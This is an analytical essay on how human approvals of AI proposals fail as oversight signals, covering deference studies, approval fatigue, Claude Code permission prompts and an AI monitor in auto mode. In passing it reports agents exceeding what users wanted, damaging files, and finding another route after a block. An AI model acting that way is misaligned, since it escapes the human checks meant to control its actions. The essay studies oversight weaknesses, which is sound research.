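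Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from asking = σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*

*S* is the average rate at which the human's chance of permitting the action rises with its value to her. *C* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone who responds to the value of the action, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she intervened at random. If the human always says yes, *S* and *C* are both zero, so the gain is also zero.

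A robot that knows she is trusting will therefore correctly learn nothing from her permission, but a robot with the wrong model of her will learn something false. If it assumes that she judges every plan perfectly, one permission raises its confidence from 60% to certainty. Allowing for human error doesn't solve this. In the paper's model of an imperfect human, she makes mistakes more often when less is at stake, and in the extreme case she decides at random. Even if the robot expects her to permit a good action only 73% of the time and a bad one 27% of the time, one permission still raises its confidence from 60% to 80%, and a second permission for the same kind of action raises it to 92%. This model can represent a careless human, but like the zero-default models that developers often use to learn rewards, it can't represent one who is biased towards saying yes.

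Sometimes the robot shouldn't ask at all. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the earlier result as a fine balance, in which the robot must be uncertain enough to have reason to consult a fallible human, but not so uncertain that it asks too often to be efficient.

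In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) extend the off-switch game to cases where the human and the AI see different things. They prove that if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, the pair can do as well as possible without the AI ever asking the human. This formalizes the case of a supervisor who is right to defer. The result assumes that both want the same outcome and that asking doesn't itself lower their payoff.

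Their example of a mixed case is an AI that helps someone delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the deletion code is the legacy kind, written for 1.0, or the modern kind, written for 2.0, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
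|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, her best response is to permit the code only on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the AI asks only about modern code and runs legacy code at once, since the worst outcome of legacy code is mild. When she permits modern code, the AI can infer that she has version 2.0, because her decision depends on the version, which she knows and the AI doesn't. If she permitted modern code out of trust, it would crash her computer half the time.

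### How suggestions change labels

Supervisors rarely copy all of a system's suggestions or none of them, so experimenters measure the influence of suggestions by comparing people who see them with people who don't. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, producing over 7,000 annotations. The excerpts included 200 from a New York series about health and vaccination and 200 from a Boston series. The main comparisons used the New York excerpts. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggested themes as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers on the form.

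The overlap between the crowd's themes and GPT-4's was 40% in the control group and 81–87% in the groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions. For themes that all five people chose, the overlap rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted GPT-4's answers. Agreement between annotators, which researchers often treat as a sign of quality, rose partly because the annotators were all looking at the same suggestions.

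The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude from the data. Unaided annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 New York excerpts, making it one of the rarest. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade GPT-4 by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the right themes and adds fewer wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same both times. Scores for Llama, a model from Meta, rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79.

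Some of this shift may be an improvement, because the themes are matters of interpretation and a suggestion can draw attention to something a reader missed. The study has no independent correct answers to show how often this happened. But even if every change was an improvement, the second score is a poor measure of GPT-4, because GPT-4's own suggestions had influenced the answers it was scored against.

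The annotators don't seem to have been rushing. Those without suggestions spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt, and those with GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra time, but they showed no sign of the time savings the researchers had predicted. About 11.6% of answers to basic comprehension questions were wrong, with no significant difference between groups. People who saw suggestions mostly reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. So the shift in labels occurred among people who were apparently doing the task properly, but we can't tell from these figures whether they deferred to the suggestions, anchored on them or came to agree with them.

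### Research after seeing the answer

Recchia and colleagues tested whether giving supervisors more time to investigate makes their judgements more independent. In their study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

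GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants' final answers were right on 74%, or 73% if they had also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true in a second wave of the study, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An answer about surgery may contain six claims, five of them true. A researcher who already believes the conclusion can verify those five and become more convinced, even though the sixth is wrong. Someone reading her log would see 20 minutes of diligent work and would not suspect blind trust.

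Ten other people researched the same questions with no AI answer to start from, and they were right 73% of the time. The group was small and its members were not randomly assigned, but the result suggests that unaided research could find the answers about as often as GPT-4 did. If an unaided researcher and GPT-4 made mistakes independently, an answer on which they agreed would be right 89% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since both may get the same hard questions wrong. An unaided researcher could still check GPT-4's answers, but much of the value of that check is probably lost if she reads them first.

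### Whether trust follows accuracy

Deference would do less harm if people's trust in a system roughly matched its reliability. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether it does. In the third, 420 students answered 30 reasoning questions and then received advice on five of them. On the first four, an AI assistant was either always right or always wrong. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint. Half the students learned the correct answer after each question.

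The share of students who gave up their correct answer on the fifth question was:

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students adjusted their trust to the assistant's record when they got feedback. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. In an earlier experiment, students answered questions they were unsure about and got no feedback. The assistant persuaded them 90% of the time if it had always been right and 89% of the time if it had always been wrong.

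Trust in the assistants also started high. The fourth experiment compared AI and human advisers, all instructed to argue for assigned answers. When the adviser disagreed with a participant on the first question, the AI prevailed 83% of the time and the human 50%. Over the whole experiment, the figures were 83% and 65%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start out trusting AI and lose that trust when they see it fail, rather than building trust as it succeeds. But one of their exploratory comparisons suggests that a good record made the AI more persuasive.

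These assistants had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, so the percentages probably don't apply to ordinary tools. A line of suggested code is more like the one-line hint. The importance of feedback is more likely to generalise. A programmer whose tests fail a minute after she accepts a change finds out how good the tool is. An annotator who never hears what happened to her labels may trust a bad system as much as a good one, in which case her acceptances won't show whether the system is good.

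An experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), reported in *Bias in the Loop*, supports the same conclusion. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves and presented them as the work of an AI. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this had no effect on how people handled the next seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with fixed beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table afresh. It is also possible that many did not realise the early suggestions were wrong, which would fit what happened to the students without feedback.

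### Where people did not defer

In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, the more confident participants were at the start, the less likely the adviser was to change their minds. Pooling the experiments, they estimate that the AI would persuade 82% of people who held a correct answer with 50% confidence, but only 60% of those who held it with 90% confidence. The one-line hint changed far fewer minds than a conversation, even though both recommended the same answer.

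People also catch some kinds of error more often than others. Beck and colleagues planted errors in four of the last seven suggestions they showed. People caught 82% of typing errors, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to notice. Nobody in the study worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of these errors people missed because they trusted the AI and how many because the task was hard. An acceptance is therefore good evidence that a suggestion contained no obvious slip, but poor evidence that it followed the rules.

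Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance in the same study. People who had expressed more favourable views in an earlier survey let more errors through. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Excessive distrust, called algorithm aversion, makes rejections less reliable, just as deference makes acceptances less reliable. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey. Researchers also cannot assign attitudes at random, so scepticism may accompany some other trait that helps people find errors.

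One candidate is need for cognition, psychologists' term for the enjoyment of effortful thinking. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored higher on it were somewhat harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation. In Beck and colleagues' study, a financial bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

Asking questions helped some people. In their other study, Recchia and colleagues had 192 participants discuss four difficult questions with a chatbot, whose direct answer was right for three of them. Participants moved towards its answer less when that answer was wrong. In 72 cases they ended up right despite the chatbot's direct answer being wrong. In 40 of these, they had caught it contradicting itself or pieced the solution together by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, the chatbot gave the correct answer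 during the conversation. Half the participants had also read arguments for both possible answers beforehand. They were more accurate than the other half when the chatbot was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

### The case for following a better judge

Arguably, much of this behaviour is sensible. If the system is the better judge, a supervisor should want to follow it, and her considered preference is then for whatever it proposes. After talking with the chatbot, the 192 participants were right 71% of the time, while the chatbot's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so on average they would have done better by copying it.

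The objection is often correct about the decision itself, but it doesn't follow that each acceptance is evidence about the proposal. A supervisor who accepts 1,000 proposals because she trusts the system has made one judgement, about the system, which the log records 1,000 times. That judgement may be valuable, especially if she has seen how the system's earlier proposals turned out. But if a developer counts it as 1,000 separate approvals and retrains on them, the system learns mostly from its own outputs.

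It also matters what the system judges better than the supervisor. A coding assistant may know better than a programmer which of two functions runs faster, but it doesn't necessarily know how much speed she would give up for code that her colleagues can read. The proof that an AI need not ask the human applies when the human's observations add nothing to its own, but most supervisors know something about their own aims that the system doesn't. In the off-switch game, the robot doesn't know what the human wants. If the human defers to the robot on that as well, it has no other way to find out.

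Supervisors can also defer selectively. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found signs that participants may have answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This is a good way to get questions right, but it makes acceptances hard to interpret. People usually reject an answer because they believe they know the right one, but they may accept an answer either because it matches what they know or because they have no answer of their own. The strategy will help less as models correctly answer more of the questions that people can.

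Designers can encourage people to use their own judgement by changing when the system gives its answer. Harvard's engineering school describes experiments by Zana Buçinca, Krzysztof Gajos and Maja Malaya in which 316 and then 964 people chose exercise prescriptions for fictitious patients. Earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues had found that people accept wrong recommendations even when they could have made the right decision alone. In the new experiments, a learning algorithm chose whether to show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer, based on the person's skill, their need for cognition and the AI's confidence. When the researchers trained it for accuracy, people made better decisions than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases the person and the AI together did better than either alone, which could not have happened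 if the person had just copied the AI.

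## Accepting without examining

A supervisor who defers has at least judged the system. Supervisors also accept proposals without judging anything, because they have stopped reading them or no longer read them well. This fatigue takes three forms, which have different causes.

Habituation means responding less to something as it repeats. A programmer who stopped to read a permission prompt in her first week just presses the key by her fourth. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which reviews earlier research on such prompts, notes that repeated warnings get less attention over time. In the simpler of the two models above, this is a fall in the attention rate *a*. Attention may not recover much overnight, since the prompt looks the same the next day.

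A tired supervisor, by contrast, may still read everything, but she gets less out of it. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones adds up. In the log-odds model, this lowers *k*, the weight of a proposal's value in her decision. In the earlier example, a supervisor with a default of +3 accepted a very bad proposal, with *k* × gain at −6, 5% of the time. If tiredness halves *k*, the sum rises from −3 to 0 and she accepts it 50% of the time, even though her standards and default are unchanged.

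People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on this prevalence effect. People who search images for a target make more errors when targets appear in no more than a tenth of them, and they give up sooner on the images without one. Researchers have found the effect among airport screeners and in breast cancer screening. Knowing that errors are rare is enough to cause it, even without a long shift. That knowledge moves the supervisor's default towards accepting and lowers her attention rate, because she has less to gain from looking. In the earlier example from Matějka and McKay's equations, the supervisor's best strategy was to stop looking once more than 88% of proposals were good, and the share of good proposals among permission prompts is probably well above that.

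### What a 97% approval rate means

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% acceptance rate and takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex.

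The approval rate alone can't show that. If 2% of prompts deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%, and Claude Code's users approve 97%. In every 1,000 prompts, users would refuse 30 and 20 would be bad, so the refusals could include all of the bad prompts or none. The approval rate limits the catch rate only when bad prompts outnumber refusals. If 100 of the 1,000 were bad, for example, users could have caught at most 30% of them.

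Anthropic's second piece of evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may well be because users read plans and approve permission requests without reading them, but a plan also contains many decisions. If a plan had 16 steps and users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, they would reject 39% of plans while paying no more attention to each step than to a permission request. Users also commonly reject a plan to ask for changes.

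Prompts also tend to give the supervisor less to read than plans do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative of the formats it compares. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code is in the script. A programmer can read that prompt carefully and still learn almost nothing, so her approval is weak evidence.

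Many users have stopped the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. For nearly all of them, the rule covered every shell command or was broad enough to have the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Among 290 reports of agents damaging files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 80 in which the user had approved actions automatically and 31 in which the user approved a prompt that did not make the effect clear. Because these are all reports of damage, they don't show how often automatic approval goes well. If a log marks every command allowed by an advance-approval rule as "approved", those entries all reflect one decision, which the user may have made months earlier to get rid of the prompts.

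### One dangerous command per session

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which prompts are bad, so Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

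Every approval of that prompt was a mistake, no matter how common bad prompts are in ordinary work, so the study avoids the problem with the 97% figure. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

A supervisor who examines 15% of proposals and refuses 90% of the bad ones she examines would have a catch rate of 13.5%, close to the testers' rate. The testers may have been that inattentive, or they may have read more of the prompts and failed to recognise the danger, and one planted command isn't enough to tell which.

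Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when they met it after 50 or more other prompts. If testers approve 97% of safe commands throughout, as users do overall, an approval is 1.17 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one early in a session, and only 1.02 times as likely after 50 prompts. A refusal is 5.7 times as likely for a dangerous command as for a safe one early on, but only 1.7 times as likely later, because testers still refuse a few safe commands by mistake and now refuse hardly any dangerous ones on purpose.

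Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews each risky action and blocks those it judges dangerous. This model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused 137 of those 937 (15%) but only 6 of the 116 that the model let through (5%), so the commands it let through were apparently harder for people to recognize as well. Adding the testers' refusals to the model's would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

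The company's interest is a reason to examine the design, though the count of 143 is hard to dispute. The check is meant to stop "clearly dangerous" commands and does less well on subtler cases. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the company warned that it could not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark, AmPermBench, on which automated permission systems missed some of the cases where an agent exceeded its authority after an ambiguous request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said, or a similar action they had approved earlier, as consent. This matters for anyone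 learning from approvals, because an approval that nobody thought about can authorise a later and more dangerous action.

The setting was also artificial. None of the testers' own code was at risk, which would make most people less careful, but they knew they were being evaluated, which would make many people more careful. It is unclear which effect was larger. A programmer working on her own company's database might catch far more than 13.6%.

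The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. A hasty tester who approves everything immediately will get through more prompts in an hour than a careful one, and so is more likely to meet the planted command after the fiftieth prompt. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show it. To explain the whole fall, careful testers would have to be at least 3.4 times as common in the early group as in the late one (17 divided by 5). That would be a large difference, so some of the decline is probably real, but a smaller difference could still account for a good part of it.

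### The parole judges

The best-known evidence of decision fatigue has a similar weakness. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, most of them on parole requests. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

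Danziger and colleagues suggested that making decisions tires judges, who then fall back on the easier default of refusing the prisoner's request. Favourable rulings did take longer, 7.4 minutes on average against 5.2, and needed longer written verdicts. If the explanation is right, fatigue makes a parole judge's refusals unreliable, just as it makes a programmer's approvals unreliable because approving is the programmer's easier answer.

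The order of the cases may explain much of the pattern. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, who told them that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. Such prisoners are also less likely to win. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation, but they did not report how much of it remained, as Chatziathanasiou (2022) points out in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*.

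Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce a similar curve. He simulated a judge who decides every case on its merits, takes cases in random order and avoids starting any that would overrun the session. Favourable rulings take longer, so they are less likely to fit into the last few minutes. With five minutes left, 12% of favourable cases would fit, against 46% of unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases are favourable, only about 13% of those that fit would be favourable. The judge starts the next session with the case that was too long, which is more likely than average to be favourable, so the share of favourable rulings jumps after the break.

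This judge needs a rough idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues say that the judges did not know the details of upcoming cases. When Glöckner removed this foresight, a decline appeared only if he also dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study did, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before. That decline was much smaller, at roughly 15%. His simulations show that the original data would look much the same if fatigue had little or no effect, though they don't prove that judges never tire.

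Approval logs can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of a product's users refuse 10% of prompts and stop using it after 20 prompts, while the other half refuse 1% and continue. The refusal rate will drop from 5.5% to 1% after the twentieth prompt, although nobody's attention has changed. The prompts may also change, with fewer unfamiliar commands and more that the programmer has already checked.

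A later study, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), looked for tiredness among nurses who advise patients by telephone and found no evidence of it. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers for the journal, Communications Psychology (2025), assessed the plan before the researchers ran the analysis. It covered more than 230,000 judgements, according to SUCCESS (2026). If the decline among Anthropic's testers is real, habituation may explain it better than tiredness, because a programmer sees the same box each time with a slightly different command in it, while a nurse speaks to a new patient on each call.

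### Sending cases to an expert who tires

In a branch of machine learning called learning to defer, a model answers the cases it can handle and defers to a human expert on the rest. Older methods assume the expert is equally accurate all day, but some researchers now build systems that account for changes in the expert's accuracy.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead make the expert's accuracy depend on how many cases she has already handled. It rises during a short warm-up and then declines according to

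accuracy after *n* cases = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(*s*(*n* − *m*)))

where *s* is the steepness of the decline and *m* is its midpoint. With one of their example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and peaks at 100% after 10 cases. It is still 98% after 50, but it drops to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100, on its way to a floor of 70%. Every case the system passes on moves the expert further along this curve, so sending her an easy case now makes her worse at a hard one later. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a system that takes this cost into account while keeping the expert's share of the work within set limits. It was more accurate than the older methods however they divided the work.

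All the experts in these tests were simulations that followed the assumed curve, made random mistakes and never recovered within a session. The results show what a developer could gain by knowing the shape of an expert's decline, but not whether real experts decline this way. The study of nurses is a reason to doubt that they do.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) describe a system that learns the expert's pattern from training data instead of assuming a single curve, and also adjusts to whether her recent answers were right. As part of their evidence, they looked back at people who had labelled a standard set of small images. They found nine who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. Searching a large pool for big drops will turn up some that are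 luck, so this is evidence that such drops exist, but not that they are typical.

When Mou and colleagues replayed the real answers of three annotators, the new method beat the standard one by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Their chest X-ray test used a simulated radiologist. They based its decline over the working week on a study of trainee doctors, but exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to tell apart. They say nobody should use the method for high-stakes decisions before testing it with real clinicians.

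They also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning, meaning that the radiologists raised more false alarms as the morning went on. Whatever the cause, a drop in performance doesn't always mean letting more things through.

Even the adaptive version depends on information that an acceptance log usually lacks. Mou and colleagues train their system on examples with known correct answers, and during use it receives feedback on whether the expert was right. Withholding that feedback lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points when the expert followed her usual pattern, because the system had already learned it. A developer who has only a programmer's approvals has no data from which to learn the programmer's pattern.

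### Too many cases of one kind

Routing also changes the mix of cases that the expert sees. Pesenti and colleagues tested three routing methods on chest X-rays, where 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the system handled 90% of all cases itself, it still passed between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs to the expert. When they made one class rare in the training data of other datasets, the routers also sent the expert a disproportionate number of cases from that class.

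They then tested how an unbalanced stream affects people. The 226 participants each sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of both, one saw 90% smooth galaxies and one saw 10%. Nobody learned whether their answers were right. Participants made more mistakes on the common kind, the opposite of the prevalence effect, in which people make more mistakes on the rare kind. They correctly identified 79% of smooth galaxies when 10% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were and 62% when 90% were.

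Pesenti and colleagues suspect what psychologists call the test-taker's effect, in which a student who has answered "B" five times in a row begins to doubt the sixth "B" because tests don't usually repeat an answer that often. In the unbalanced groups, participants who switched to the other answer were more likely to be wrong the longer their streak had been. The researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the main result, so it still needs to be confirmed. Tiredness is an unlikely cause because accuracy did not fall over the 150 images, a number the researchers had chosen to avoid tiring people.

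Long streaks may therefore produce false refusals as well as missed errors. A programmer who approves 60 commands and refuses the next may have spotted a problem, or she may feel that a refusal is overdue. That feeling is probably less common with permission prompts than with galaxies. Participants who didn't know the mix of galaxies may have expected roughly equal numbers of each type, while a programmer expects nearly every command to be fine, so a long run of approvals shouldn't surprise her.

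### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that the way AI agents are designed means "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while judging plans, commands and results that arrive faster than she can read them. The interface prompts her often but gives her little help in understanding the prompts, so she falls back on quick habits. The agent also does the work that used to keep her skills sharp. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when she has to step in. They add that approvals from tired users can end up in training data and teach agents to produce work that is easy to approve without scrutiny.

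This position paper reports no new experiment, and its claims have different amounts of support. The planted commands are good evidence that people often approve prompts without taking them in. It is also plausible that design contributes to this, since users push back on plans far more often than on one-line commands, though part of that gap is arithmetic. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that its participants' repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

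Designers can also reduce the number of prompts people have to review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% drop in Claude Code prompts from running commands inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area where they can do limited damage. This only helps if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

The evidence that overseeing an agent does lasting damage to a person's abilities is much weaker. The decline among the testers, even if all of it is real, is a loss of attention rather than skill, because nobody forgets what a dangerous command looks like within one session. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss in other settings, developers' self-reports, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this measures whether months of approving an agent's actions make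 someone worse at judging them. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same supervisors over time, with some approving many more actions than others.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They also expect agents to improve faster than people can adjust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data that offer some support for the objection. Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned to ignore the prompts and watch the work. But they may just give the agent longer tasks, with more occasions to interrupt. The data also don't show whether they interrupt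 at the right moments.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving human attention for decisions that need it, taking breaks, rotating between tasks and regularly practicing without AI. Auto mode follows the first recommendation, and this changes what an approval means. Suppose 20 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, and a check blocks 89% of the dangerous ones and, as in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, 0.4% of the safe ones. It would block about 18 dangerous commands and 4 safe ones, and 2 dangerous commands would run without anyone seeing them. In practice Claude often finds another route after a block, but if every blocked command went to the programmer, she should refuse about four in five. The developer could then learn a great deal from approvals she had considered, but if she still approved by habit, she would be wrong most of the time.

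## Accepting because refusing costs more

A rested supervisor who reads a proposal and thinks it is wrong may still accept it because refusing is more trouble than accepting. In the earlier example, an annotator has to justify overruling a label in writing. She can see that the system has labelled a husky as a wolf, but correcting it takes a minute and she has 400 photos to finish by lunch, so she presses Enter to accept the label. She would probably correct it if she didn't have to write a justification. A break might change her decision if she were tired, and proof that the system is unreliable might change it if she were deferring, but neither would change it here because she is rested and already knows the label is wrong.

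The most common source of workflow pressure is probably having to do the work oneself, since a programmer who refuses a function usually still needs one. Pre-filled forms create less pressure, because leaving a field alone takes no effort and changing it takes a few clicks and some typing. Time limits and quotas make that extra time matter more, so even a one-minute correction matters to someone whose manager counts completed cases.

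Some workplaces demand a written reason only for refusals. The UK Home Office's IPIC tool recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group thinks this also pushes officials towards accepting, though the extra time might equally make them less nervous about rejecting.

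The UK's information regulator, the ICO, quotes a Home Office statement that IPIC is not trained and that staff have no acceptance or rejection targets. But a target for completed cases would also favour acceptance if accepting is the quickest way to complete a case.

### Why small costs can have large effects

In the log-odds model, the extra cost of refusing has the same effect as making the proposal better:

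Take the earlier example in which 80% of proposals are good, with *k* = 1 and a value gain of +2 for a good proposal and −2 for a bad one. Adding a cost of refusing gives these results:

| Cost of refusing | Share of all proposals accepted | Share of bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 98% | 92% |
| 0.46 or more | 100% | 100% |

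A cost of 0.25, only an eighth of the value of a good proposal, cuts the catch rate from 47% to 25%. Most of this drop comes from the default rising from 2.1 to 2.8. Once the cost reaches 0.46, her best strategy is to stop looking.

Time limits also make examination harder, which lowers *k*. The supervisor then has a stronger reason to accept and less chance of noticing what is wrong.

### Accepting now and checking later

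Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion because that is the easiest way to examine it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) observed this among 21 programmers using the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which showed a suggestion in grey when the programmer paused. Each participant worked on a programming task for up to about 20 minutes, then immediately watched a recording of their screen and labelled each stretch with one of 12 states, such as writing new code or checking a suggestion.

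Participants accepted 34% of the 1,024 suggestions they saw. They accepted 12% of those that appeared while they were thinking about new code to write, 80% of those they were checking, and 98% of those they were putting off thinking about.

The 98% partly reflects how the study defined "deferring thought", which was accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it, while planning to verify it later. Participants could see in the recording what they had done, so they were unlikely to choose that label for a suggestion they had refused. Their later edits are more informative, because they edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. They labelled 61 stretches as deferring thought, which is roughly one acceptance in six if each involved a different suggestion.

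Participants had practical reasons to accept suggestions before checking them. Accepted code appears in colour, which makes it easier to read than the grey text of a suggestion. Copilot also often suggested code one line at a time, and a single line can be impossible to judge alone. In one example, Copilot suggested a line that called a function nobody had written yet, then suggested the function itself a few lines later. A programmer who refused the first line might never have seen what Copilot would suggest next. Length doesn't seem to explain why participants postponed the check. The suggestions they accepted before checking averaged 76 characters and the ones they checked first averaged 69, a difference that could be chance.

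A log taken at the keystroke records approval before the programmer has made up her mind, and the acceptance stays in the log even if she deletes the line a minute later. The log also understates how carefully she checks. For postponed suggestions, the average checking time was 3.3 seconds up to the keystroke, but 15.2 seconds with later checking included. So someone who presses Tab very quickly may be about to read the code carefully.

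Mozannar and colleagues suggest counting only accepted suggestions that are still in the code after some period, such as ten minutes. This would remove suggestions that programmers checked and deleted, but keep any they meant to check and forgot. When participants accepted a suggestion and postponed checking it, they went straight on to verify it only 53% of the time.

Programmers can still accept code a line at a time, as they do with Cursor's Tab model, but they now also give larger tasks to chat assistants and agents. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) let 40 freelance developers use any AI tools they liked, and Claude and ChatGPT accounted for 70% of the recorded sessions. A developer might ask for a feature, question the answer, copy half of it and rewrite the rest, without ever explicitly accepting or rejecting it. Padmakumar and colleagues argue that measures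 based on accepting or rejecting an output fail for this kind of work.

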